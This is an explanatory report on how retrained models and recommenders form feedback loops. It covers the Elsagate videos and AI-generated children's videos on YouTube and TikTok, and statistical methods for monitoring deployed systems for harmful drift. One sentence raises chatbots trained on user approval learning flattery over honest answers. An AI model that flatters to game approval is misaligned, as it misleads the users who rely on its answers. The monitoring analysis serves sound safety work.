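*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about medicine with a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It predicts survival from how fast each tumour grows and treats only the patients with a good forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the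 patients who would have benefited.

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and used to give all of them the treatment. In this invented example, 70 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours live for six months with or without the treatment. For patients with fast-growing tumours, the figure is 50 per cent with the treatment and 30 per cent without it. When the hospital starts to follow the model, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with bad forecasts now do even worse.

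If doctors give extra treatment to patients whom a model flags as high-risk, and the treatment works, many of the predicted deaths don't occur and the model appears less accurate. An operator that retrained or withdrew its model whenever accuracy fell would treat this success as a fault. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature, but that is enough to show that accuracy after deployment can't establish whether a model helps people.

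Hardt applies the same mathematics to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models, with real data in place of the stable signal. If a tenth of each round's training data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real data shrinks by 10 per cent per round. Progress is far slower if the developer keeps all the old generated text in the pool. In the long run, a hundredfold increase in the number of rounds then closes only about 37 per cent of the remaining gap. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Under these assumptions, a model trained with no real data at all stays as it is, but earlier studies that Hardt cites found that repeated training on generated text can make models degenerate. When the model does converge, it converges on the real text, including anything harmful in it.

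### Loops that change people's tastes

In Hardt's watch-time example, a video's appeal stays the same and only its placement changes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, consider what happens if recommendations also change the user's interests. In their model, a user's interest in an item can rise or fall each time the user sees it. They call the system degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it began. The degeneracy is strong if interest eventually stays beyond any given distance from its starting point, and weak if it may still return between departures.

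Both results require the service to keep showing the item forever. Weak degeneracy then follows if interest can always rise further once it is above some level and always fall further once it is below that level, and if a technical continuity condition holds. Even an interest that wanders at random, with no reinforcement, meets these conditions. Strong degeneracy also requires steps of limited size and reinforcement strong enough that, on average, high interest rises further and low interest falls further by at least some fixed amount each time.

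In a linear version of the model, the outcome depends largely on whether each viewing raises or lowers the user's interest. Let μ_t be the interest after t viewings, with μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) · μ_t + b. If k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to about 17 after thirty viewings. If k = −0.1, because the user gets bored, it falls to about 0.04. For any k between −2 and 0, interest approaches a fixed level and the loop does not degenerate.

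Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user with degenerating interests and five recommenders, each of which chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. During the 5,000 rounds, all except the one that chose at random soon narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. Random choice still led to degeneration, but much more slowly. Adding small random errors to a recommender that otherwise knew the user's interests perfectly made the degeneration worse, because the errors helped it find the items with the strongest reinforcement. The researchers built reinforcement into the simulated user, so these results show how recommenders differ if tastes behave this way, but aren't evidence that they do.

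Jiang and colleagues propose two remedies, continual random exploration and a pool of items that grows at least in proportion to time. The invented service's 10,000 uploads a day may not meet the second requirement, because an "item" in the model can be a whole category. If a child is interested in a type of video, a thousand new uploads of that type add nothing to the pool. In a children's service, random exploration of new uploads will also sometimes select an unsuitable video that the classifier missed.

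People also lose interest for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, extended the model and found that random noise in a user's interests doesn't prevent the loop, but occasional resets limit it. If interest returns to its starting range once every 100 steps on average, its expected rise can't exceed 99 steps of average size. They too tested this only in simulation, and nobody knows how often real children's interests reset.

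### Tests on real users and real data

Evidence from real platforms gives limited support for runaway loops. *CIRS* (2022) analysed 7,176 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. When the app repeatedly recommended similar videos within a short time, users watched a smaller part of each video and spent less time in the comments. In the linear model, this corresponds to a negative k, at least in the short run. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracked how narrow users' viewing was over seven days. Viewing stayed about as narrow for active users and became steadily narrower for inactive ones. If heavy use caused the narrowing, one would expect the opposite.

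Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's influence from users' own preferences. Their automated accounts watched 60 videos from a real person's history. For the next 60 videos, one account continued with that person's history while the others followed only YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched political videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched, especially where the person watched a lot of far-right material. The difference didn't grow or shrink as they watched more. In another experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, and the far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage. Getting away from earlier recommendations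 may be harder on other platforms. *PersonaAct* (2026) sent simulated viewers to three Chinese video platforms and found that their ability to do so depended on both the platform's design and the viewer's behaviour.

The YouTube study is good evidence against a rapid slide into extreme political content after the company changed its algorithm in 2019. It is weaker evidence about slow feedback loops, because a person's viewing history may already reflect years of recommendations, and the comparison counts all of it as preference. The experiment also did not follow the recommender through months of retraining.

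Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on political attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments can't rule out effects that take months.

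Simulations that start from real data can cover longer periods. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of purchases on Amazon and music listening on Last.fm with eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly. They varied how often users accepted recommendations, from never to always. Individual users' consumption became less diverse over time, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But this happened at every setting, even when users never accepted a recommendation, so recommendations can't be the whole explanation. A likely cause is the simulation's rule for unaided choices, which took 40 per cent of the options from what a user had already chosen most often.

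Recommendations clearly affected how purchases were spread across products. Barlacchi and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few take all the sales. For one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient ended at 0.71 if users ignored recommendations and 0.95 if they always followed them. On the Last.fm data the differences were small. In both cases the increase in concentration slowed over time and seemed to be levelling off. Other findings are also mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study in which users became more alike with every round of retraining, and others in which recommendations broadened what individuals consumed.

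None of these studies measured how often small children saw violent videos. Such videos can harm a child without changing the child's tastes, since even one can be upsetting.

### From continued learning to harm

The argument that continued learning leads to harmful behaviour can be set out as follows:

1. The operator repeatedly trains the model on data from its own use.
2. The model's outputs influence those data.
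3. Retraining moves the model towards whatever scores highest on the proxy target.
4. Some harmful outputs score higher on the proxy target than acceptable ones.
5. Nothing else in the system stops the harmful outputs.
6. Therefore, continued learning will make the system promote harmful outputs.

The operator decides whether a model learns from its own use. The watch-time predictor learns this way, while the suitability classifier learns mostly from reviewers' labels. But if reviewers see only the videos the classifier lets through, nobody will correct it when it wrongly blocks a harmless one.

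There is good evidence that a model's outputs influence its data, though how strongly varies between systems. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes measuring this strength by how much more people consume the same item when it appears in a better position. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers a matrix for rating strength and severity separately. The argument doesn't depend on outputs influencing the data. Without feedback (β = 0), the violent video settles at 0.3 minutes and the harmless one at 0.2, so the violent one still comes first. Feedback at β = 0.9 widens the gap from 0.1 minutes to 1.0.

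The claim that retraining moves towards the highest score on the proxy target holds only under certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues assume weak influence and a strongly convex penalty. Hardt allows strong influence but assumes a stable signal, enough regularisation or rescaling, and continued exposure for every kind of video. Even then, the ranking follows the signal only if feedback is about equally strong for every kind. A real recommender will meet these conditions approximately at best. When they fail, the ranking may follow something other than the signal, which is no safer.

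No theorem can establish that harmful outputs score higher. If frightened children switch off a violent video after ten seconds, it scores low, and retraining demotes it instead of promoting it. But the premise holds if some violent videos are among the most gripping, even if violent videos don't hold attention better on average, because the service shows each child only a few videos out of many thousands. The same question arises for chatbots trained on user approval, where flattery may score higher than an honest answer.

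The operator can do most about the last premise, that nothing else stops the harmful outputs. The suitability classifier is meant to make that premise false, but even when it meets its target, it lets through one unsuitable video a day. If videos were chosen at random from the 10,000 uploaded daily, few children would see it. A predictor that ranks by watch time will show it to many of them if it holds their attention. The classifier's average error rate therefore understates how much unsuitable material children see.

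If all the premises hold, the system will rank some harmful videos highly, but it won't necessarily keep getting worse. That would require something like the self-reinforcing tastes in Jiang and colleagues' model, with endless repetition and no resets, and the evidence for this is weak.

Freezing the model would not necessarily make it safe, since a watch-time predictor can be harmful from its first day. But a model that keeps learning can also learn to recommend harmful material that didn't exist when the system was last tested. In the example above, this took eleven nights, and nobody at the company decided to promote the video. Uploaders can also see which videos do well and make more like them, so the ranking may increase the supply of such videos. This possibility matters for the violent videos YouTube recommended to children.

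## Violent and disturbing videos in children's recommendations

From about 2016, YouTube's recommendations led small children to videos in which familiar cartoon characters did frightening, violent or sexual things. Reddit users collected examples under the name "Elsagate", after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. Some of the videos also appeared in YouTube Kids, the company's separate app for children.

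Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, compared these videos with ordinary cartoons. They collected videos using search terms typical of Elsagate and labelled a sample by hand. Of the videos with "Spiderman" in the title, 83 per cent were disturbing, as were 79 per cent of those with "Peppa". The shares are this high because the researchers searched for such videos. But harmless cartoons had the same words in their titles and tags, and image-recognition software found the same kinds of character in both sets of thumbnails. Some uploaders had filed disturbing nursery rhymes and Peppa Pig imitations under "Education" or "Music". The researchers concluded that an adult would often have to watch the video itself to know whether it was safe.

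For a classifier that receives only thumbnails and titles, such imitations are a case of concept drift.

### What YouTube changed in 2017

The company's main public response was Wright's *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* (YouTube, 2017), published on 22 November, which listed five measures. YouTube age-restricted videos that combined family characters with mature themes or adult humour. This affected YouTube Kids because, according to Papadamou and colleagues, the app by default excluded only age-restricted videos. YouTube had also removed advertising from 3 million videos since June for showing family characters behaving violently or offensively, and then from another 500,000. Automated tools would look for suspect videos and pass them to human reviewers. The remaining measures dealt with comments, advice to makers of children's videos, and outside experts.

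Wright also reported that YouTube had closed more than 50 channels in a week. YouTube closed them under a separate rule, on videos that may endanger the children who appear in them, so the figure doesn't measure how many cartoon imitations the company removed.

In a letter to creators that December, YouTube (2017) blamed "bad actors" for videos that "masquerade as family-friendly content". The same month, it said it had begun training machine-learning systems on child safety and would publish regular enforcement figures from 2018.

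The age restriction changed the rule for what was acceptable as well as how it was enforced. A crude Spider-Man parody could be acceptable on the main site in October and off limits to children in November, even though the video had not changed. Any classifier trained on the older decisions would have needed new labels. None of Wright's five measures changed what the recommender was designed to maximise.

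### How often a child would have met them

Papadamou and colleagues tried to measure exposure after these changes. They counted a video as disturbing if it was aimed at children aged one to five but would get an American film rating of PG or higher. This definition covers sexual content and child abuse, but also injections, insect attacks and horror sound effects. Much of what they counted is therefore milder than the word "violent" suggests.

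Two of the researchers and one of 76 students labelled each video in a sample, and the majority label was used. Of the 4,797 labelled videos, 929 were disturbing and 1,513 were suitable. The rest were adult material not aimed at small children, or harmless videos of no interest to them. Agreement among the labellers was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They then trained a classifier on titles, tags, thumbnails and statistics such as views and likes. With all four categories, it was right 64 per cent of the time. When they merged the categories into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", accuracy rose to 84.3 per cent, though labelling every video appropriate would have scored 71.9 per cent. Across the whole collection, the classifier labelled 1.1 per cent of 233,337 Elsagate-related videos inappropriate, and 0.4 per cent of 154,957 other children's videos. Nearly all the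 "Elsagate-related" videos were harmless because the group included everything within three recommendations of a search result.

The researchers' software imitated a toddler by running a search, opening one of the top ten results at random, then following random recommendations for ten steps. It did this 100 times for each search term. The study's best-known result, that 3.5 per cent of these runs reached an inappropriate video, comes from Elsagate search terms with the offensive words removed. For other children's searches, such as "learn colors for kids", the figure was 1.3 per cent. The paper's summary describes the 3.5 per cent as the figure for a child who starts from appropriate videos, and later papers have repeated that description.

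Both figures are probably too low by the study's own definition. The researchers inspected all 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the walks and found that 286 (84.6 per cent) were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it had passed and found that 1.6 per cent were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, roughly ten for every one it caught. If the disturbing videos were spread evenly, about 16 per cent of ten-video walks would contain at least one. This estimate rests on about five disturbing videos in the sample, and some of the walks started from the crudest search terms. But even if only 0.5 per cent of the passed videos were disturbing, the classifier would have missed about three times as many as it caught.

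The study is also often cited for how slowly YouTube acted. By May 2019, 20.5 per cent of the labelled disturbing videos had gone offline, against 9.65 per cent of the suitable ones, though uploaders had deleted some of these themselves. YouTube had put an age restriction on 6.9 per cent of the disturbing videos that remained, which left about 74 per cent of all the labelled disturbing videos open to anyone. The disturbing videos were 942 days old on average and the suitable ones 866 days, but these ages do not measure how long YouTube took to find the disturbing videos. The sample also excludes every video that YouTube removed before the researchers began collecting, so its overall removal rate may have been much higher.

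These findings measure exposure, but they can't show whether continued learning caused it, because the researchers never compared the recommender before and after retraining. Their simulated toddler also clicked at random, whereas a real child picks the thumbnail that looks most exciting, and the recommender responds to that choice. The researchers also couldn't collect data from YouTube Kids, which offered no suitable access. Two years later, *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (Papadamou, 2021) still described the algorithm's role in promoting such material as "not entirely understood".

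### Audits of 2025 and 2026

More recent audits mostly concern teenagers. For *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) set up accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram and judged 3,000 videos by hand. On YouTube, 15 per cent of the short videos that the younger accounts received while scrolling were harmful, compared with 8.17 per cent for the older accounts. The researchers chose the loosest parental settings to imitate a child whose parents take little interest. Nearly all the harmful videos were of low severity, which included comedy about sensitive subjects, and none that the younger YouTube accounts received while scrolling was of high severity. The researchers suggest that algorithms built for engagement may explain the age gap, but they didn't test this.

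*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) draws on 36,971 videos collected in France, Italy and Sweden through accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified a sample of them from eight still frames and the accompanying text. When accounts with a stated age of 13 only scrolled, it classified 24 to 28 per cent of their videos as harmful, depending on the country. The highest rate, 48.6 per cent, was for accounts with a stated age of 19 in Italy. "Harmful" covered thirteen categories, including alcohol, gambling and sexually suggestive videos, some of which TikTok allows for adults.

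When the accounts searched for terms such as "blood" or "casino" in the local language, 35 to 56 per cent of the results were harmful. Afterwards, the share of harmful videos in their feeds returned to within a few percentage points of its earlier level. Saffari and Pierri conclude that search, rather than recommendation, was the main route to harmful videos. The quick return is only weak evidence against a feedback loop, because the accounts paused for just half a second to a second between scrolls and so gave TikTok almost no watch time to learn from.

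The rates are uncertain, because Gemini's agreement with native speakers was only 0.42 on the same kind of scale as before. An earlier audit of TikTok in Italy shows how much the results depend on the method of judging. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, gave GPT-4o only written descriptions of the videos. It classed fewer than 10 per cent as harmful when accounts scrolled and about 28 per cent when they searched, with little difference between 13-year-olds and adults. Those rates imply that at most 19 per cent would be harmful in a sample drawn equally from scrolling and searching, but native speakers who watched 100 videos sampled that way found 41 harmful. Much or all of the increase for 13-year-olds in Italy, from under 10 per cent in this audit to 28 per cent in the later one within a year, could therefore come from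 using a judge that looked at the pictures.

TikTok also has a separate mode for American children under 13, with no search, no comments and videos that an outside partner helps to select. In *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025) found that 401 of the 485 different videos they saw there, or 83 per cent, were not directed at children. The most common category was nature, and only nine videos were inappropriate, some of them sexually explicit or profane. The researchers worry that children will get bored with landscapes and lie about their age to reach the ordinary app. Selecting videos in advance appears to keep most harmful material out, but children may not want to use the resulting service.

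### AI-generated videos for children

The makers of the Elsagate videos had to animate or film them, a step that generative AI has made nearly free. In a conversation published by the think tank Brookings (2026), the paediatrician Jenny Radesky described YouTube tutorials on earning money from children's attention with AI-made nursery rhymes. Their advice was "Just make them at scale and something will trend." LA School Report found one channel, Jo Jo Funland, that had posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, about 50 a day. By comparison, Sesame Street has posted about 3,900 in twenty years.

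Uploading at such volume makes it more likely that an unsuitable video will get past a filter. A single uploader who sends the fictional service 50 unsuitable videos a day will get about one through each day, even if the classifier meets its target. If children watch that video, the uploader can copy it the next day without knowing why it passed. This is also a feedback loop, but it changes the supply of videos and doesn't require children's tastes to change.

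The most widely quoted figure on these videos, that over 40 per cent were AI-generated, comes from a New York Times investigation, which Fortune (2026) dates to February. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026) reprints it. Over several weeks, the reporters watched videos from popular children's channels, then scrolled through YouTube's recommended short videos for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos, but the 40 per cent figure refers to a single session, after a "Wheels on the Bus" video from the channel CoComelon. They give no average for the other sessions. Their examples are more strange than violent. In one, a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. YouTube requires uploaders to label realistic AI videos, but not animated ones for children.

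In response to the examples the reporters sent, YouTube barred five channels from earning advertising revenue and from appearing in YouTube Kids, and removed three videos from the app. It had already closed 16 channels in January 2026, which together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, as part of a wider campaign against mass-produced AI videos. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that people who make their own videos without showing their faces complain that the campaign penalises them too.

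Counts of AI-made videos vary with the definition and with who is counting. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* puts the AI-made share of TikTok videos aimed at children at 57.4 per cent. Kapwing sells video-editing software, and its definition, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, includes low-quality compilations with AI voiceovers. The figure does not measure whether the videos are harmful.

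*Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes a TikTok trend of AI-generated videos showing violence involving fruit and vegetables. Journalists turned this into headlines such as Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026). But the source is a short essay based on first-hand monitoring of TikTok, as The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’* points out. It involved no experiment or clinical assessment, so it is evidence that the videos exist but not of how they affect children.

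### Four explanations

Hostile uploaders are part of the reason a service with so many harmless cartoons recommended these videos. The copied titles and thumbnails are hard to explain otherwise, and advertising gave uploaders a reason to go where the children were. Papadamou and colleagues also found that disturbing videos had a higher share of likes than suitable ones, which they took as a sign that someone was manipulating the ranking. YouTube also blames hostile uploaders in its letter to creators, as one might expect from a company under criticism. Their activity accounts for the supply of videos and the timing of the problem, but uploaders can't place a video in a child's recommendations unless the ranking rewards it.

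Another possibility is that YouTube had a classifier that worked and then fell behind as uploaders changed their methods. The evidence for this is limited. YouTube Kids had filters, but the company did not announce until December 2017 that it had begun training machine-learning systems on child safety, and Papadamou and colleagues describe a process that relied heavily on viewers' reports. Before the announcement, YouTube may have had no model trained to recognise this kind of video, and so none that could become outdated. The case for a lag is stronger after 2017, because most of the videos labelled disturbing were still openly available eighteen months later, although some of them may have met the researchers' definition of disturbing without breaking YouTube's rules.

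A feedback loop on watch time would require the disturbing videos to hold attention unusually well, and each retraining to promote them further. The limited evidence points mildly the other way. Among the Elsagate-related videos, the suitable ones had substantially more views than the disturbing ones. In *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025) studied 4,492 short videos that three platforms recommended to profiles aged 8 and 16. Videos made for children drew more views, likes and comments than others. Mentally distressing videos drew fewer views and likes, and violent or sexual ones showed no clear difference. But views from people of all ages are a poor measure of how long a four-year-old watches, and an average can hide a few gripping videos.

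The simulated walks don't suggest a trap either. Most of the inappropriate videos appeared at the first step, and they became rarer at later steps. In the Elsagate-related collection, 3.3 per cent of the recommendations attached to an inappropriate video led to another one. That is five times the rate for appropriate videos, but the rest led to harmless material. A loop could still have operated over months of retraining on real children's viewing, but outsiders could not have observed it.

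The last explanation is that the target was wrong from the start. It rewarded engagement and left out suitability, so disturbing cartoons could rise without drift or a feedback loop. This fits how the problem came back, since the AI-generated videos of 2026 differ from the Elsagate videos in content and production but reach children through the same recommendations. In 2026 YouTube was testing surveys that ask viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. These ratings may come closer to what the company wants than watch time does, but two-year-olds don't answer surveys. The weakness of this explanation is that outsiders know YouTube's actual target only roughly.

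The recommender's wrong target, uploaders seeking money and a filter that didn't cover their videos are enough to explain what happened. Continued learning may have made it worse, but no published study measures by how much. YouTube could have found out by keeping a frozen copy of its recommender beside the one it retrained, giving both the same new uploads, and having reviewers count the disturbing videos near the top of each list before any child saw them. The difference between the two counts would have shown how much the learning since the freeze contributed.

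## Monitoring a deployed system for harmful change

The comparison YouTube could have run requires people to watch videos, which is slow and expensive. An operator will also want metrics it can collect automatically, but the easiest ones to collect are the least informative about harm.

### Inputs, outputs, performance and harm

The fictional video service can chart its inputs within minutes and without labels: the length, language and thumbnail of each upload, and how many fields are blank. These charts reveal broken pipelines and many cases of covariate shift, but they don't show whether a change matters. They also miss the kind of concept drift that the deceptive thumbnails cause.

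Outputs are the model's scores and decisions. The suitability classifier normally blocks about 5.5 per cent of uploads. If that rate jumps to 9 per cent overnight, something has changed in the uploads, the pipeline or the model. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the classifier can miss more violent videos while wrongly blocking more harmless ones.

Measuring performance requires labels, which the company gets much sooner for its watch-time predictor than for its classifier. But accurate watch-time predictions are not evidence of suitability.

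The company can't observe whether a video frightens a child, so the nearest practical measure of harm is the share of recommended videos that reviewers judge unsuitable. The reviewers' sample should include videos in proportion to how often children see them, because a sample of uploads would give a video that nobody opened the same weight as one that 100,000 children watched.

### Comparing two periods

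A two-sample test assesses whether two batches of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Suppose reviewers watch 4,700 randomly chosen recommendations in March and another 4,700 in April. They find 24 unsuitable videos in March and 47 in April.

1. Assume that the true rate did not change. This is the null hypothesis. The best estimate of the common rate is then 71/9,400, or 0.76 per cent.
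2. Calculate how far apart the two monthly rates would typically be by chance. This standard error is √(0.0076 × 0.9924 × 2/4,700), or about 0.18 percentage points.
3. Divide the observed difference of 0.49 points by the standard error. The result is about 2.7.
4. Compare the result with a cut-off. If nothing had changed, it would lie outside ±1.96 only 5 per cent of the time, so the company rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the rate has risen.

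The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does the same for a whole distribution, such as the classifier's scores. It compares the share of uploads below each possible score in the two periods and takes the largest gap. With n uploads in each period, a gap larger than about 1.36 × √(2/n) is significant at the 5 per cent level. This threshold is 6 percentage points for 1,000 uploads but only 2 points for 10,000, so a busy service will detect changes too small to matter.

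Dolin and colleagues therefore propose testing separately for a change in the data and a fall in performance. Their null hypotheses are:

- Data: p(before) = p(after), where p is the distribution.
- Performance: M(before) − M(after) ≤ τ, so any fall in the measure M is within the tolerance τ.

Suppose the tolerance τ is 2 points, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 91.5 to 88.5 per cent between two samples of 1,000 labelled uploads. The standard error of the difference is 1.3 points. The 3-point drop is good evidence that accuracy has fallen, but not that it has fallen by more than 2 points. To show a fall of more than 2 points at the 5 per cent level, the company would have to observe a drop of about 4.2 points or label more uploads.

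Dolin and colleagues would test first for a change in the data, then for lost performance, and then look for the groups affected. This order reduces the number of labels needed, but if the first test covers only inputs, deceptive thumbnails will never trigger the second test. Their test for concept drift also compares labels, so the company would have to keep labelling some uploads even when nothing seems wrong.

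A company can miss a gradual decline if it compares accuracy only with the previous month. If accuracy falls by one point every month, the monthly drop will never exceed a tolerance of 2 points, although accuracy falls by 12 points in a year. Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed minimum, which would detect this decline. For declines that affect only one group, they suggest comparing the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. If errors move from English to Polish videos, that distribution changes even though average accuracy stays the same.

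### Adding up small changes

Waiting for two full samples can take weeks. Suppose reviewers check 200 recommended videos a day. If the rate of unsuitable videos rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent, they will find an average of two a day instead of one. They can't reliably detect this change from a single day's count, because even at the old rate they would find two or more on 26 per cent of days.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses. If x_t is the number found on day t, then

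S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 1.5),

where 1.5 is halfway between the two daily averages. Finds of 2, 1, 3, 2 and 3 on successive days take the sum from zero to 0.5, 0, 1.5, 2 and 3.5. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

The company raises the alarm when the sum reaches its chosen limit. If the limit is 6 and daily counts follow the Poisson distribution (the usual model for rare, independent events), a false alarm occurs about once every 580 days on average. The chart detects a doubling of the rate after about 11 days, or roughly 2,300 reviewed videos. A lower limit would detect changes earlier but cause more false alarms. These figures assume that the old rate is known. If it was really 0.6 per cent, false alarms will be more frequent.

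Dolin and colleagues cite earlier work that used CUSUM charts to track the inputs of medical AI. The same method can track harm, but a chart of inputs can't detect harm that occurs while the inputs stay the same.

### How many videos reviewers must watch

The sample of 4,700 videos per period comes from a standard formula. Let p₁ be the old rate and p₂ the new one. To detect the change with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance that the test finds it, at the 5 per cent significance level, each period needs

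n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

To detect a rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent, reviewers need to watch about 4,700 videos per period, which takes 157 hours at two minutes a video. Detecting the same doubling among Polish videos alone requires 4,700 Polish videos. If only one recommendation in ten is Polish, a simple random sample would have to contain 47,000 videos, so sampling the Polish ones separately takes less work.

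The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. If reviewers watch 1,000 videos and find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. Suppose the company wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 recommendations are unsuitable. It needs a sample so large that, at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have at most a 5 per cent chance of finding none:

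(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≤ 0.05.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 videos are unsuitable, reviewers must check about 30,000 videos, or 1,000 hours of viewing, and find no unsuitable ones. If they find one, they must check about 47,000 in total and find no others. A service whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of showing no unsuitable videos in a sample of 30,000. If children watch a million videos a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 unsuitable showings daily.

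Both calculations assume that the reviewed showings are independent, and Dolin and colleagues make the same assumption within each period. A recommender violates it by showing one popular video to thousands of children. A popular violent video can therefore appear in the sample many times, which makes the count vary more than the formulas predict, so the company needs a larger sample.

Automated monitors cost so little to run that a company can set up too many. Suppose a service tracks ten measures for each of twenty languages and formats, and each of these 200 monitors has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per day. The service will get two false alarms a day on average, or 730 a year. If five real problems also occur in a year and each raises one alarm, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Engineers who have investigated several hundred false alarms may well ignore the next alarm.

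The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day at 5 per cent, each monitor must use a significance level of 0.025 per cent. There would still be a false alarm on about 18 days a year. The sample needed to detect the doubling also rises from 4,700 to about 12,000. Dolin and colleagues point to less strict methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false.

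Frequent checking also creates false alarms. A company that runs an ordinary 5 per cent test every day will get one about every twenty days, even with a single monitor. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to confidence sequences, which are ranges for an unknown rate that stay valid however often the company checks. Such guarantees hold only under certain conditions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) concerns systems that adapt during use, whose monitored scores can depend on one another over time. Adaptation can strengthen this dependence, and a monitor whose guarantee requires interchangeable scores may then raise more false alarms than it should. The nightly retrained predictor may have the same problem.

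### Monitoring without labels

Because labels are expensive, researchers have tried to detect shift without them. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared the main ways of detecting shift in images. They altered handwritten digits and small photographs in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing many examples of one class. The best method ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores for each class and applied the Bonferroni correction. Across all the shifts, it raised an alarm on average 19 per cent of the time with 10 images, 47 per cent with 100 and 79 per cent with 10,000.

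Shifts that affected few images were harder to detect. When a tenth of the images had changed, the method found the shift 25 per cent of the time with 100 images and 66 per cent with 10,000. Unsuitable uploads make up 0.5 per cent of the fictional service's total, so even a complete change in their style would be a much smaller shift than any of these.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. One test found a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes had slightly different shapes. To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old data from new. People then label the cases it most confidently identifies as new, and the operator checks the original model's accuracy on those. This requires labelling only a thousandth to a hundredth of the sample. The researchers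 say they don't offer the method as a defence against adversaries, who could change the inputs without changing the scores, much as an uploader does by trying thumbnails until one gets through.

Nguyen and colleagues went further and designed D3M, the monitor mentioned earlier that should raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model worse. It works in three steps:

1. Train. The engineers train the classifier with a final layer that represents a range of plausible parameters instead of a single set. From this range they can draw many slightly different versions of the model.
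2. Calibrate. They take a batch of ordinary cases that they kept out of training, and count how often each version disagrees with the main model. They record the highest rate of disagreement, then repeat this with many other batches.
3. Flag. During deployment, they calculate the same figure for a batch of new, unlabelled cases. If it is higher than in, say, 90 per cent of the calibration batches, they raise an alarm.

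Suppose that in 90 per cent of the calibration batches of 50 uploads, no version disagreed with the main model on more than six uploads. If a version disagrees on eleven of today's 50, the batch probably contains uploads whose correct label the training data did not determine, and the classifier's labels for those uploads may be no better than guesses.

In tests with a 10 per cent false-alarm level and batches of 50 cases, D3M detected 69 per cent of harmful shifts in heart-disease records from different hospitals, 74 per cent in a collection of photographs and 99 per cent in tissue images. An older method, Detectron, detected 82, 83 and 96 per cent respectively, but it needs the original training data and further training at every check. With batches of ten, D3M's rates fell to 38, 40 and 89 per cent. Its results on the heart-disease records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation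 of 33 percentage points for batches of 50.

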